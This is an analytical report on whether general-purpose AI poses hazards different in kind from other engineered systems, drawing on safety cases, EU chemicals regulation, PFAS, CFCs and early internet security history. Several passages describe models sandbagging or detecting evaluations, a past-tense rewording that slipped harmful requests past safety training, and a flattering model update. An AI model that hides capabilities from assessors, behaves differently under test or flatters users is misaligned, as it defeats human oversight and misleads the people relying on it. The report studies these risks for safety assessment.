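# Does General-Purpose AI Pose a Different Kind of Hazard from Other Engineered Systems?

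## What would make AI's hazards different in kind

General-purpose AI means AI models, and the systems companies build on them, that can do a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to do them. For example, the same chat assistant can draft a letter and correct a spreadsheet. Safety engineering is a much older field that covers aircraft, railways, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Safety engineers look for the ways a design could hurt people, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and change the design until the remaining danger is tolerable. AI companies and governments have begun to borrow from the field, but researchers disagree about how far its methods will apply to general-purpose AI.

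Some argue that general-purpose AI breaks the assumptions behind those methods. People can type anything into such a system and use it for almost anything, new abilities appear as developers make the models larger, and the system may behave differently when someone is testing it. Others reply that chemicals, software, the internet and human workers were also open-ended, and that engineers and regulators managed them, sometimes badly, but well enough for people to keep using them. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the idea that AI safety is continuous with safety engineering the Engineering Conception. It gives as an example a 2023 proposal by Weidinger and colleagues to model the study of AI's harms on system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complex systems.

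### Basic terms

The standards bodies ISO and IEC define a hazard in their Guide 51 as a potential source of harm. Boiling water in a kettle is a hazard in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses a narrower definition, an event or activity that could cause harm. The ISO/IEC definition suits AI better, because a model's ability to write a computer virus is a potential source of harm before anyone uses it.

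A system's hazard space is all the ways it could contribute to harm, whether or not anyone has listed them. A kettle's hazard space includes scalds and electric shocks, as well as a toddler pulling the cord or a student boiling soup in it until the element burns out.

Hazard analysis is a structured procedure for finding hazards and their causes before harm occurs. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a kettle's designer can go through the parts one at a time and ask what would happen if each failed. If the switch sticks, for example, the water boils away and the element overheats. Fault Tree Analysis starts with the harm, such as a kitchen fire, and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

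A completeness claim is a claim that a hazard analysis has found every hazard that matters. For example, a designer makes one by signing a list of eleven hazards and adding that no others matter.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A kettle's safety case might be that it is acceptably safe for boiling water in a home because it switches itself off when dry, as it did in every one of several hundred trials. This argument does not cover using the kettle on a rolling boat.

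Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures and that someone must decide to accept. People still scald themselves with well-made kettles, and manufacturers, regulators and buyers accept this risk because a kettle has to boil water to be useful.

### Four claims of novelty

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why classical safety cases fit AI badly. The paper, by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University of Ottawa, starts from practice in aerospace, rail and nuclear power. In those industries, designers work to a precise specification, the same input gives the same output, and engineers can look for hazards systematically. Once the finished system has passed its checks, the argument for its safety stands until someone changes the design.

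The tasks of general-purpose AI are open-ended. Developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and find out afterwards what it can do. Nobody has written a full specification to check its behaviour against. Lee and colleagues say traditional safety cases rely on listing all the hazards before operation begins, which they conclude is infeasible for AI.

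The inputs are unbounded too. The same paper points out that a model's behaviour changes with the wording of a prompt, the documents the system retrieves and the tools it can use, so its safety properties depend on more than the model itself. Bengio and colleagues describe open-ended domains, settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use the system.

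Abilities may also emerge with scale. Lee and colleagues argue that a larger model, or one that has been trained further or connected to new tools, can acquire abilities that appear in no requirements document. Bengio and colleagues call such abilities emergent when they appear unexpectedly during training and would have been hard to foresee even for someone who knew every detail of the training.

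The remaining claim, that AI may behave strategically, comes from sources other than the CSIRO group. Bengio and colleagues report that models in experiments have performed worse under evaluation than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. They also warn that behaviour in experiments may not generalise to deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats such concealment as a threat to risk management, since an assessor who sees only a model's weaker performance would approve it on false grounds.

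Lee and colleagues think AI differs from other engineered systems because its assessors are still discovering what they are assessing long after an aircraft's assessors would have finished. They do not think uncertainty alone sets AI apart, since safety cases already handle probabilities, human operators and systems that drift from their original condition. Their evidence is a review of 112 studies, so they have argued, but not measured, that a full hazard list is infeasible. They still support safety cases and propose templates that developers would keep updating as tests reveal new behaviour.

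### AI as a normal technology

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

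Much of the argument in "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rests on a distinction between AI methods, the applications firms build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Methods can improve quickly, but they argue that harm comes mainly from deployment, which is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 applications that use statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most still used decades-old techniques. Safety is a large part of the reason. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody can know in advance.

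They also cite this slowness in answer to fears that a system might pursue its instructions to destructive lengths. An organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until it has performed reliably in less critical ones. A robot that robs a shop when told to fetch paperclips quickly will never be put in charge of a factory. They call deception, in which a system only pretends to behave, "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine the inside of a model, AI can help to detect deception as well as practise it, and further protections work outside the model. Email filters, for instance, catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

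Narayanan and Kapoor present all this as a worldview and a forecast of the median outcome, to be developed in later essays, and they leave out military AI. They accept that complex models make it hard to anticipate all the conditions of use during testing. They also expect some applications of AI to resemble social media, where harm was hard to trace to a product, commercial pressure worked against the public interest and regulators were slow. The two camps therefore disagree less about the limits of testing than about whether developers can detect a deceptive system and whether there will be time to learn from its mistakes.

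### Managing without a complete list

No industry has ever had a complete list of its hazards, though classical safety cases may well have claimed that engineers had analysed them all. No procedure could produce such a list for anything people use in the open world, because an analysis can establish that a particular hazard exists but not that every hazard has been listed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of current AI safety cases, points out that practitioners treat the search for hazards as unfinished for as long as a system is in service. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the older high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents. They would have had far less to learn if their lists had been complete.

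What let them manage, then? A large part of the answer is that engineers guard against kinds of trouble and do not need to know each cause. A fuse cuts the current when a flex frays, and it does so equally for a fault that nobody ever imagined. But it can do this only because such faults show up in the wiring as too much current. Tests, inspections and trial periods rely on facts of the same sort about the thing they protect. Six of them cover most of what is in dispute about AI:

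1. Uses fall into a manageable number of kinds.
2. Behaviour on tested inputs predicts behaviour on untested ones.
3. Behaviour at small scale, with theory, predicts behaviour at large scale.
4. The thing assessed is the thing in use.
5. The thing assessed does not act on the knowledge that an assessment is under way.
6. Small failures come first and leave time to correct.

One could divide the ground differently, and no system has ever met all six perfectly.

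People use kettles almost entirely to boil water, so a manufacturer has only a few kinds of use and abuse to consider. With AI, the range of uses depends greatly on whether one assesses a model or a product. A small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues say this makes it hard for anyone to follow the full range of uses or test for it beforehand. A single application can be quite narrow. Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers who score bids for public contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the AI and the human reviewer disagreed at a rate of 2.8 per cent, against 3.0 per cent for two humans. The difference is less than one bid in the 200, and reviewers who agree may both be wrong, so the result shows little about the quality of the scoring. It does show that assessors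 can ask a definite question about a general-purpose model once someone has given it a single task.

The condition on tested inputs depends less on the number of inputs than on whether the system handles them all by the same rule. A pocket calculator that adds ten-digit numbers accepts about 10²⁰ pairs of them, and a machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need some 3,000 years to test them all. Engineers don't need to, because the circuit handles every pair by the same rule, so they can infer from the circuit diagram and a modest sample that the rest will work. This reasoning sometimes fails. In 1994, Intel's Pentium chip was found to get certain rare divisions wrong because a table inside it lacked five entries. But engineers could trace the error to the table and work out which divisions it affected.

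A language model comes with no such diagram. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training. By a standard statistical result, assessors who can only sample a system's behaviour can be 95 per cent confident, after n independent trials without a failure, that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, provided that the trials resemble real use. Three thousand clean trials put the rate below one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users. If each made one request a week, that bound would still allow 700,000 failures a week. The bound does not apply to a person who is searching for inputs that fail, since that person is not sampling at random.

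Scale matters because few builders can test everything at full size. If a carpenter doubles every dimension of a shelf, its weight increases eightfold but the cross-section carrying it only fourfold, so the stress from the shelf's own weight doubles. A small shelf that holds doesn't prove that a big one will, but theory tells the carpenter how much extra stress to allow for. The question for AI is whether any theory allows similar predictions. Bengio and colleagues say that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

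An AI model may change after it has been assessed. Aircraft manufacturers freeze their software after certification, but Lee and colleagues observe that people who build on someone else's AI model often cannot, because the model's owner may change it without notice. If OpenAI had altered its model halfway through the bidding pilot, the results on 200 bids would have described a model no longer in use. Small changes can matter. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, further training to make language models sound warmer raised their chance of errors, such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

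A kettle works the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen, but Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the official emissions test and turned up the exhaust controls while it lasted. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions as the cars drove on ordinary roads. The fifth condition had failed, and this somewhat more expensive test restored it. The worry about AI is that the model itself might distinguish testing from ordinary use without any engineer having designed it to, and by signs that the assessors have not identified.

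The condition on which the two sides disagree most is learning from small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to prove itself step by step, as earlier technologies did, and note that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how fast each round of trials could grow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by contrast, says that some harms, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon, could be irreversible or global, and that capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. Estimates of how fast AI has spread depend on the measure. Bengio and colleagues say that it has gained users faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor look at hours of use, citing an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, though this amounted to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Neither measure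 quite fits the sixth condition, because a few installations with access to something dangerous could matter more than millions of people using AI for everyday tasks.

### Difference in kind and difference in degree

A system differs in degree from its predecessors when a condition still holds but is more expensive to meet or less certain. Suppose the kettle maker begins exporting to forty countries. Voltages, plugs and water hardness vary, so there are more kinds of use to consider and testing costs more, but the laboratory still does the same kind of work.

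A system differs in kind when a condition fails and more effort with existing methods cannot restore it. Suppose a model recognised every test its assessors could construct and behaved well in all of them. Running more tests would give no evidence about its behaviour outside tests. The assessors would need another source of evidence, perhaps a way to infer the model's tendencies from its internal computations, but Bengio and colleagues judge current techniques for this unreliable. This example is more extreme than anything they report about actual models.

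These definitions apply to one condition at a time, and failing one need not be disastrous. A shopkeeper cannot be sure that a new cashier is as honest alone as when the manager is watching. The shop can still operate because theft from a till usually starts small and shows up in the evening count. In this case, the sixth condition makes up for the failure of the fifth. A system that failed both would lack that protection.

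One may object that the label "different in kind" is unimportant, since enough differences of degree can matter as much as one of kind. For example, suppose three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous event in a hundred, so that all three miss the same event once in a million. If each gets worse and misses one in ten, all three miss the same event once in a thousand. The danger is then a thousand times greater, even though more effort could still repair whatever failed. A difference in kind may also be harmless, as with a toy chatbot that could tell whenever it was being tested, which would differ in kind from a kettle without being dangerous.

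Whether a hazard is different in kind affects the choice of remedy, but it doesn't measure how severe the hazard is. When the three safeguards have become less reliable, the owner can spend money on them and expect to restore the original protection. When a model can detect that it is being tested, spending money on more tests of the same sort is wasteful, and the good results may falsely reassure people. The choice is then between finding a new method and restricting what the system may do. By classing deception with ordinary engineering problems, Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect betting that it will turn out to be a problem of degree, which raises the question of what evidence would show whether they are right.

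The boundary between kind and degree is less sharp than the definitions suggest. "More effort" has to mean effort that somebody could actually make, or else a hazard that needed a million years of testing would count as different only in degree. The phrase "existing methods" also means that a classification can change as methods improve. The carpenter would once have had to build the shelf by trial and error, until someone worked out how weight and strength grow with size. If researchers learn to read a model's internal computations reliably, a difference in kind under the fifth condition could become one of degree.

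## Chemicals: regulating substances whose uses nobody can list

Acetone can thin paint, dissolve superglue or remove nail varnish, and the company that sells a drum of it does not know which use the buyer intends. Chemical regulators therefore had to deal with open-ended use long before AI developers did. They have kept the first of the six conditions roughly true for most substances by sorting uses into categories. Where they failed, the damage was large, and some of it will last for centuries.

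Europe's main chemicals law is the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), usually called REACH, for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. It set up the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki.

### Registration and exposure scenarios

A company's duties under REACH depend first on how much of a substance it makes or imports in a year. At one tonne or more, it must register the substance with ECHA and submit safety data, a principle officials sum up as "no data, no market". Larger tonnages require more data. At one tonne, the data include whether the substance irritates skin and whether it damages the DNA of bacteria. At ten tonnes, ECHA normally expects a 28-day animal study; at a hundred, a 90-day study and a test for harm to the unborn; and at a thousand, a study of effects on fertility and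 offspring.

Tonnage is a crude guide to danger, since a few kilos of a strong poison can do more harm than a shipload of chalk. But a company knows how much of a substance it sells even when it doesn't know what its customers will do with it. Most of the tests can be chosen without knowing the use, so a paint thinner and a perfume ingredient sold in the same tonnage are tested for much the same kinds of harm, which toxicologists call endpoints.

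The company must consider uses once the volume reaches ten tonnes a year, when, according to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, it must also complete a chemical safety report. To keep the number of uses down, companies describe them with a shared set of codes called use descriptors. One code means industrial spraying, another means applying something with a roller or brush, and about thirty such codes cover nearly everything workers do with chemicals. Other lists cover types of product and the ways a substance escapes into the environment. The codes mostly leave out the purpose. Spraying varnish on a violin and spraying rustproofer on a lorry can share a code because both put a mist into the air that someone may breathe.

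For each use, the company writes an exposure scenario, which sets out the conditions for handling the substance safely. It might limit spraying to four hours a day, at a concentration of no more than 5 per cent, with an extractor fan running. The supplier attaches the scenario to the safety data sheet it sends the customer.

### Working out a safe dose

To write those conditions, the company needs to know how much exposure is too much. Suppose it sells a softener for vinyl flooring, and rats that ate 50 milligrams of it per kilogram of body weight every day for 90 days came to no harm, while rats on the next higher dose had liver damage. The company would then divide the 50 milligrams by standard assessment factors from ECHA's guidance.

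One factor is 4, because small animals burn energy faster for their weight. Metabolic rate rises roughly with the three-quarter power of body weight, so the equivalent dose per kilogram falls with the fourth root of the weight ratio. A 70-kilogram person weighs 280 times as much as a 250-gram rat, and the fourth root of 280 is about 4. A factor of 2.5 allows for other differences between rats and people. A factor of 10 allows for differences among people, since a newborn or someone with a diseased liver may be far more sensitive than a healthy adult. (For workers, the guidance uses 5.) Finally, a factor of 2 allows for the fact that 90 days is only part of a rat's life, whereas a family may live with its floor for decades. The safe level is then

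50 ÷ (4 × 2.5 × 10 × 2) = 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

Toxicologists call this safe level the derived no-effect level. The company compares it with an estimate of how much softener people take in. If a 10-kilogram toddler swallows 100 milligrams of house dust a day, and 1 per cent of the dust is softener, the toddler takes in 1 milligram of softener a day, or 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. That is 40 per cent of the safe level, so the flooring passes.

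Suppose a toymaker wants to put the same softener in modelling clay, at 10 per cent by weight. A toddler who eats half a gram of the clay a day takes in 50 milligrams of softener, or 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is twenty times the safe level. The toymaker can work this out without any more animal tests. The safe level is the same for every use of the substance, so a new use requires only an estimate of how much of the substance gets into people. Toxicologists don't need a complete list of uses in advance, because they can assess each use by the dose it produces.

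The method has weaknesses. The factors are partly conventions, and the "no-effect" dose depends on how many animals were tested. If a dose harmed one rat in twenty, a group of twenty rats would show no harm about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). For some carcinogens, toxicologists cannot identify any safe dose, so they look for a level at which the risk is very small. A supplier also normally assesses only its own products. If the toddler's home also had a shower curtain and a play mat from other companies, each contributing 40 per cent of the safe level, every supplier would pass, but the toddler's total exposure would be 20 per cent over that level.

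### Uses the supplier did not foresee

The toymaker in the example is what REACH calls a downstream user, a business that uses a substance it did not make or import. Title V of the regulation, *Downstream Users* (2011), covers what happens when such a business has a use outside the supplier's scenarios. The business may tell the supplier about the use in writing, with enough detail for the supplier to assess it. The supplier then has a month, or until the next delivery if that is later, to complete the assessment. If it concludes that it cannot support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must give those reasons in writing to both the customer and ECHA, and the use becomes one that the supplier advises against.

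A supplier may also find that assessing a use would cost more than the sales are worth. In that case, the UK's Chemical Industries Association says in *Uses and Exposure Scenarios*, registrants should not supply the substance for that use.

The customer can still go ahead with a use that falls outside the supplier's conditions or that the supplier advises against, but it must write its own chemical safety report and tell ECHA about the use before starting. A business that uses less than a tonne a year need not write the report, but it must still tell ECHA, consider the risks and control them. The duty to assess a use therefore falls on whoever knows about it. How well this works depends on honest, competent customers and occasional inspections.

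The authorities regulate the worst substances directly, through authorisation or restriction. Under authorisation, the European Commission lists a substance of very high concern and sets a date after which nobody may use it without permission for a specific use. The company applying for permission has to make the case for it. Under restriction, the authorities limit or ban the making, sale or use of a substance across the EU, and it is largely up to them to show that the risk is unacceptable.

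The United States deals with unforeseen uses in another way. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue a significant new use rule, which designates either a particular use or every use beyond the current ones as new. Anyone who wants to make or process the substance for such a use must notify the agency at least 90 days in advance and wait for its review. In January 2024, the agency issued such a rule for 329 substances that companies had stopped making, so that nobody could start again without notice and review. To write the rule, the agency needed to know only how people were already using the substances, not how they might use them in the future.

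Neither approach would do much to stop someone who wants to poison people. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, therefore counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty also lists specific chemicals, but the lists mainly guide inspections and do not limit the ban. Chlorine is on none of them, because waterworks need it by the tonne, but using it as a weapon is still a breach. The treaty's inspectors found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped cylinders of it on the town of Douma in 2018. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal in Salisbury the same year was not on the lists either, and the member states added its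 family only in 2019.

The words about types and quantities matter because intent is hard to prove. A laboratory that tests antidotes may have an innocent reason to hold ten grams of a nerve agent, but nobody has an innocent reason to keep ten tonnes in a warehouse.

### CFCs and PFAS

All of this depends on toxicologists testing for the right harms. In 1928, Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, was looking for a refrigerant to replace ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when refrigerators leaked. He chose chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, because they were neither toxic nor flammable. To prove it to an audience of chemists, he breathed some in and blew out a candle with it. He was right, and manufacturers put CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam.

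CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them very safe to breathe but also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. More animal studies would not have helped Midgley foresee this, because the harm did not come from people's exposure to CFCs. Damage to the ozone layer has since become a hazard class in EU law, so chemical companies now look for it.

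PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a more recent and stranger regulatory failure, because regulators knew about the danger for years and had a modern system for dealing with it. PFAS repel water, grease and dirt and withstand heat, so manufacturers put them in rain jackets, pans, cosmetics, firefighting foam and semiconductor plants. They also break down extremely slowly, and scientists have linked some of them to cancer and reduced fertility. Even their number is uncertain. The European Court of Auditors, in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), puts it at about 10,000, while the law firm CMS, in *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, says the proposed EU restriction covers around 14,000.

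The auditors concluded that for PFAS, "no data, no market" has largely remained a theory. Most PFAS are not registered. One reason, as the French site Boursorama reported in *PFAS : le bouclier réglementaire de l'UE présente "de nombreuses failles"* (2026), is that companies make or import most of them in quantities below a tonne a year. Another is that many are polymers, long chain-like molecules such as the PTFE that coats non-stick pans, and REACH exempts polymers from registration. Tonnage was supposed to indicate exposure, but PFAS hardly break down, so small amounts from many companies add up over the years.

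Regulators also restricted PFAS roughly one at a time, and each restriction took five years on average. Meanwhile, manufacturers could replace a banned PFAS with a close relative that nobody had assessed, a practice known as regrettable substitution. A third of the 27 member states ran no targeted checks on PFAS between 2020 and 2025.

Registration does not guarantee good data either. About three quarters of the registrations ECHA checked in 2018 lacked important safety information. That share overstates the problem across all registrations, since ECHA tends to check ones it has doubts about, but it is still high for a regime that relies on what companies report.

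In 2023, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting all PFAS together, for every use. ECHA's risk committee supported EU-wide action in March 2026, and its socio-economic committee gave its final opinion on 19 November. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), the socio-economic committee backs a ban on the whole group, with exemptions for particular uses and a default transition of 18 months. It recommends temporarily exempting eight further sectors that it did not assess in detail, including printing, machinery, explosives and military equipment. It also thinks other exemptions may be necessary but lacked the data to specify them. There is no general EU ban yet. The Commission must now draft the restriction, which Boursorama expects in early 2027, and the member states will vote on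 it.

Under the first condition, sorting things into kinds was a qualified success here. The five countries gave up on assessing thousands of substances separately and treated them as one kind because they all share a property. But when the committee tried to decide which uses to exempt, it faced the same long list of uses and, even after years of work, could not get through it.

### Do capability tests and use policies do the same work?

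A capability evaluation, which measures what an AI model can do, is the nearest thing to a toxicity test. Developers might test whether a new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus or break into a computer network. The closest equivalent to a list of uses advised against is the developer's use policy, which forbids customers to use the model for purposes such as fraud or weapons.

Like a list of endpoints, a set of capability evaluations is finite and can leave out something important. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that it endorsed bad decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and admitted that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release. It has since added such a test. AI developers, like chemists, learn from harms they failed to test for, and OpenAI did so much faster than chemists learned about ozone. But adding a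 test afterwards would not undo an irreversible harm.

Test results are harder to carry over from one use to another for AI models than for chemicals. Acetone boils at 56 degrees Celsius whether a painter or a beautician uses it, but a model's score changes with the prompt and the connected tools, so an evaluation mostly describes one way of using the model. Chemical hazards also depend partly on use. Bleach is fairly safe in its bottle but gives off chlorine when someone mixes it with an acid cleaner. But chemists have a theory of which substances react, so they can list the dangerous combinations on a data sheet, which nobody can yet do for prompts.

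The larger gap is that AI has nothing like a dose. The toymaker could reuse the rat study because flooring and clay harm a child by the same route and on the same scale. No common scale covers the harm from a chatbot that leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's notes and the harm from one that writes a convincing letter for a swindler. Assessors therefore cannot measure the model's hazard once and compare it with estimated "exposures" in a hospital and a fraud gang.

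Operators can partly make up for not knowing every use of an AI system by limiting its channels. The system affects the world only through the channels that people give it, such as text on a screen, programs it can run or an account it can pay from. An assistant with no way to make payments will not make one, whatever anybody types. Channels are far fewer than uses, and an operator can cut them off without knowing what the user wants, just as an extractor fan works on any vapour. Limiting channels works well for payments but badly for text, because almost any harm that one person can do by advising another can pass through a text box.

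Use policies share the main strength of the general purpose criterion, which is that they cover purposes nobody has thought of. But the treaty's inspectors can also look at quantities, and a developer generally can't. A student's question about how a pathogen spreads may be word for word the same as a terrorist's. If the model runs on their own servers, developers can instead look at patterns of questions and suspend accounts. When they publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run, they can't see what people do with it.

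### The argument from policing

The most direct case that general-purpose AI breaks the first condition is in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint from the University of Leeds that has not yet been peer reviewed. It compares general-purpose AI with the older, narrow AI that police forces have used to match faces or predict who will reoffend.

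To build a narrow tool, developers have to define the task exactly, collect examples with the right answers, and measure how often the tool gets them wrong. They can then break down the errors by ethnicity or age. This work produces most of what a safety assessor needs, though the developers may not think of it as safety work. Building such a tool is also slow and expensive, so there are never too many for regulators to keep up with. Relins and Birks do not claim this made narrow tools safe, and they cite several that were not.

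With a general-purpose model, a police force can skip all of it. Someone writes a prompt asking the model to summarise witness statements or rank reports of children at risk, and it does so at once, with no further work. Nobody has defined a right answer or measured an error rate. Building a tool is no longer linked to finding out what it does in use, and safety work becomes optional for a tool that people are already using. Relins and Birks think this follows from the generality and low cost that make the models attractive, so better design would not restore the link. In this report's terms, they claim a difference in kind.

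They add that open-ended text often has no agreed right answer to measure against. A summary may contain only true statements and still mislead by what it leaves out. They cite a 2025 study by Rein which found that even in programming, where automatic tests can check the result, code that passed its tests was often unfit for use. They do not think human checking solves the problem either, because an officer who checks a summary properly has to read the statements, so the summary saves no time. They recommend that police forces stop operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have methods and findings for particular policing tasks.

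The best reply is that the chemical industry had no such link either until REACH created it by law. A company can make acetone without knowing anything about nail bars, and for most of the industry's history companies did. REACH required suppliers to assess the uses they knew of, required users to assess the rest, and made them exchange paperwork. A regulator could do something similar for AI by requiring a police force, for example, to define each task and test the model on it before use. The EU's AI Act already contains a step in this direction. A firm that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, will take on the legal duties of its provider once those duties apply. Separate rules determine who is responsible for a modified model.

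Relins and Birks partly concede the point. They call the evidence that would end their pause "a concrete and achievable standard", which is hard to reconcile with a difference in kind as the first section defined it. Testing one task is also more feasible than their account of open-ended text suggests. A force could take 500 old incident reports, have two officers mark the facts that no summary may omit, such as a weapon or a child in the house, and count how many the model leaves out. If it left out none, the force could be 95 per cent confident that it would do so in fewer than about 0.6 per cent of similar reports. The test would be tedious and would not measure tone or bias, but later summaries would need less checking than they would without it. In the bidding pilot, where GPT-4o scored tenders, the assessors ran much the same test on an easier task.

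Relins and Birks also argue that once people depend on the tools, evaluation will never catch up. The history of REACH partly supports them. Most industrial chemicals had been on sale for decades when it came into force in 2007, and companies had until 2018 to register them. They registered more than 20,000 substances by then, so evaluation can follow deployment. But the registrations had gaps, and PFAS mostly escaped evaluation.

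The reply is weaker where the supplier gives the user too little information to build on. A toymaker assessing modelling clay starts with the supplier's safe level and can finish the calculations in an afternoon. A police force assessing AI summaries gets only the developer's general test results, which don't show how often the model leaves a child out of a summary, so the force has to start almost from scratch. Relins and Birks go further and say it has to do original research. That seems right for a task like assessing the danger to a child, but too strong for summarising a burglary report. Either way, each new use of an AI model takes far more work to assess than a new use of a solvent, though far less to start.

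The first condition still holds for AI used for a defined task, though it is harder to meet, so the difference from chemicals is one of degree. It does not currently hold for a model that anyone may use for anything, because AI has no common measure like dose that reduces its uses to a few kinds. Whether this is a difference in kind depends on whether someone finds such a measure, and restricting channels provides only part of one.

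PFAS are also relevant to Relins and Birks's point about "low-stakes" uses of AI. Frameworks for AI in public services often reserve close scrutiny for high-stakes decisions. But a supervisor may rely on a routine summary when deciding whether a child is in danger, and if every police officer uses AI for routine paperwork, small errors end up throughout the force's records. A rule that exempts small uses would miss these errors, just as REACH missed most PFAS by exempting anything under a tonne. A regulator would have to set the threshold by the total across a force, such as the number of records that AI has written or altered, and someone would have to track that total.

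## The internet: which hazards were foreseen

European regulators were slow to act on what they knew about PFAS. The internet has a longer history of the same delay, and its builders recorded many of their worries in dated memos and papers. The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department began building in 1969 to connect research computers. The network carried any data for any purpose, so its designers could not list all its uses, just as a chemical company cannot list all the uses of acetone. By comparing the date of each warning with the date of the harm, we can test the sixth condition, that small failures come first and leave time to correct.

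### Warnings and first harms

In February 1970, a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation told the Defense Department that nobody yet knew how to keep secrets safe on a computer open to users without security clearance. The department kept the report classified until 1975, so most people who ran ARPANET computers could not read it.

Metcalfe (1973), in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, warned his colleagues that people chose passwords such as their first names or the name of their computer spelled backwards. Anyone with the right phone number could also dial in without giving a name. He was partly reporting harm that had already happened. In the preceding weeks, someone had crashed at least two major computers, and two Los Angeles high school students had got hold of the most powerful password on a third. A more serious case began in 1986, when a German hacker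 searched American military computers for documents to sell to the Soviet Union. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer working at a Berkeley laboratory, discovered him while looking into a 75-cent discrepancy in the bills for computer time.

In *On the Junk Mail Problem* (1975), Jon Postel, who edited the network's technical memos, worried about a faulty computer sending another so many messages that the recipient spent its time reading and rejecting them. Postel sometimes gets credit for foreseeing spam, but a reader commenting on Falk's *Root of All Email* (2008) pointed out that this problem foreshadows the denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a computer with traffic, and has nothing to do with email.

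Something close to what Postel described happened on 27 October 1980. The ARPANET's switching computers sent each other numbered status messages and kept the newest. The numbers ran from 0 to 63 and then restarted, so a switch treated a message as newer if its number was up to 32 steps ahead. One switch with faulty memory turned a message numbered 44 into extra copies numbered 40 and 8. Under this rule, 44 was newer than 40, 40 was newer than 8, and 8 was newer than 44, because counting from 44 past 63 reaches 8 in 28 steps. The switches therefore kept replacing each message with the next and passing it on, which made the network unusable for about four hours.

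Spam appeared before any warning that described it well. In May 1978, a salesman at the computer maker DEC emailed an advertisement to about 400 ARPANET users. The computer scientist Peter Denning wrote about "electronic junk" in 1982 and proposed filters. Mass advertising began in 1994, when two Arizona lawyers offered their immigration services to thousands of online discussion groups.

There was a clearer warning about programs that spread by themselves. In 1982, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox described "worms", programs that copied themselves onto idle office computers to divide up work. One night a copy became corrupted, and by morning about a hundred machines had crashed and the worm was still trying to copy itself onto others. Shoch and Hupp stopped it by broadcasting a shutdown message they had prepared for emergencies.

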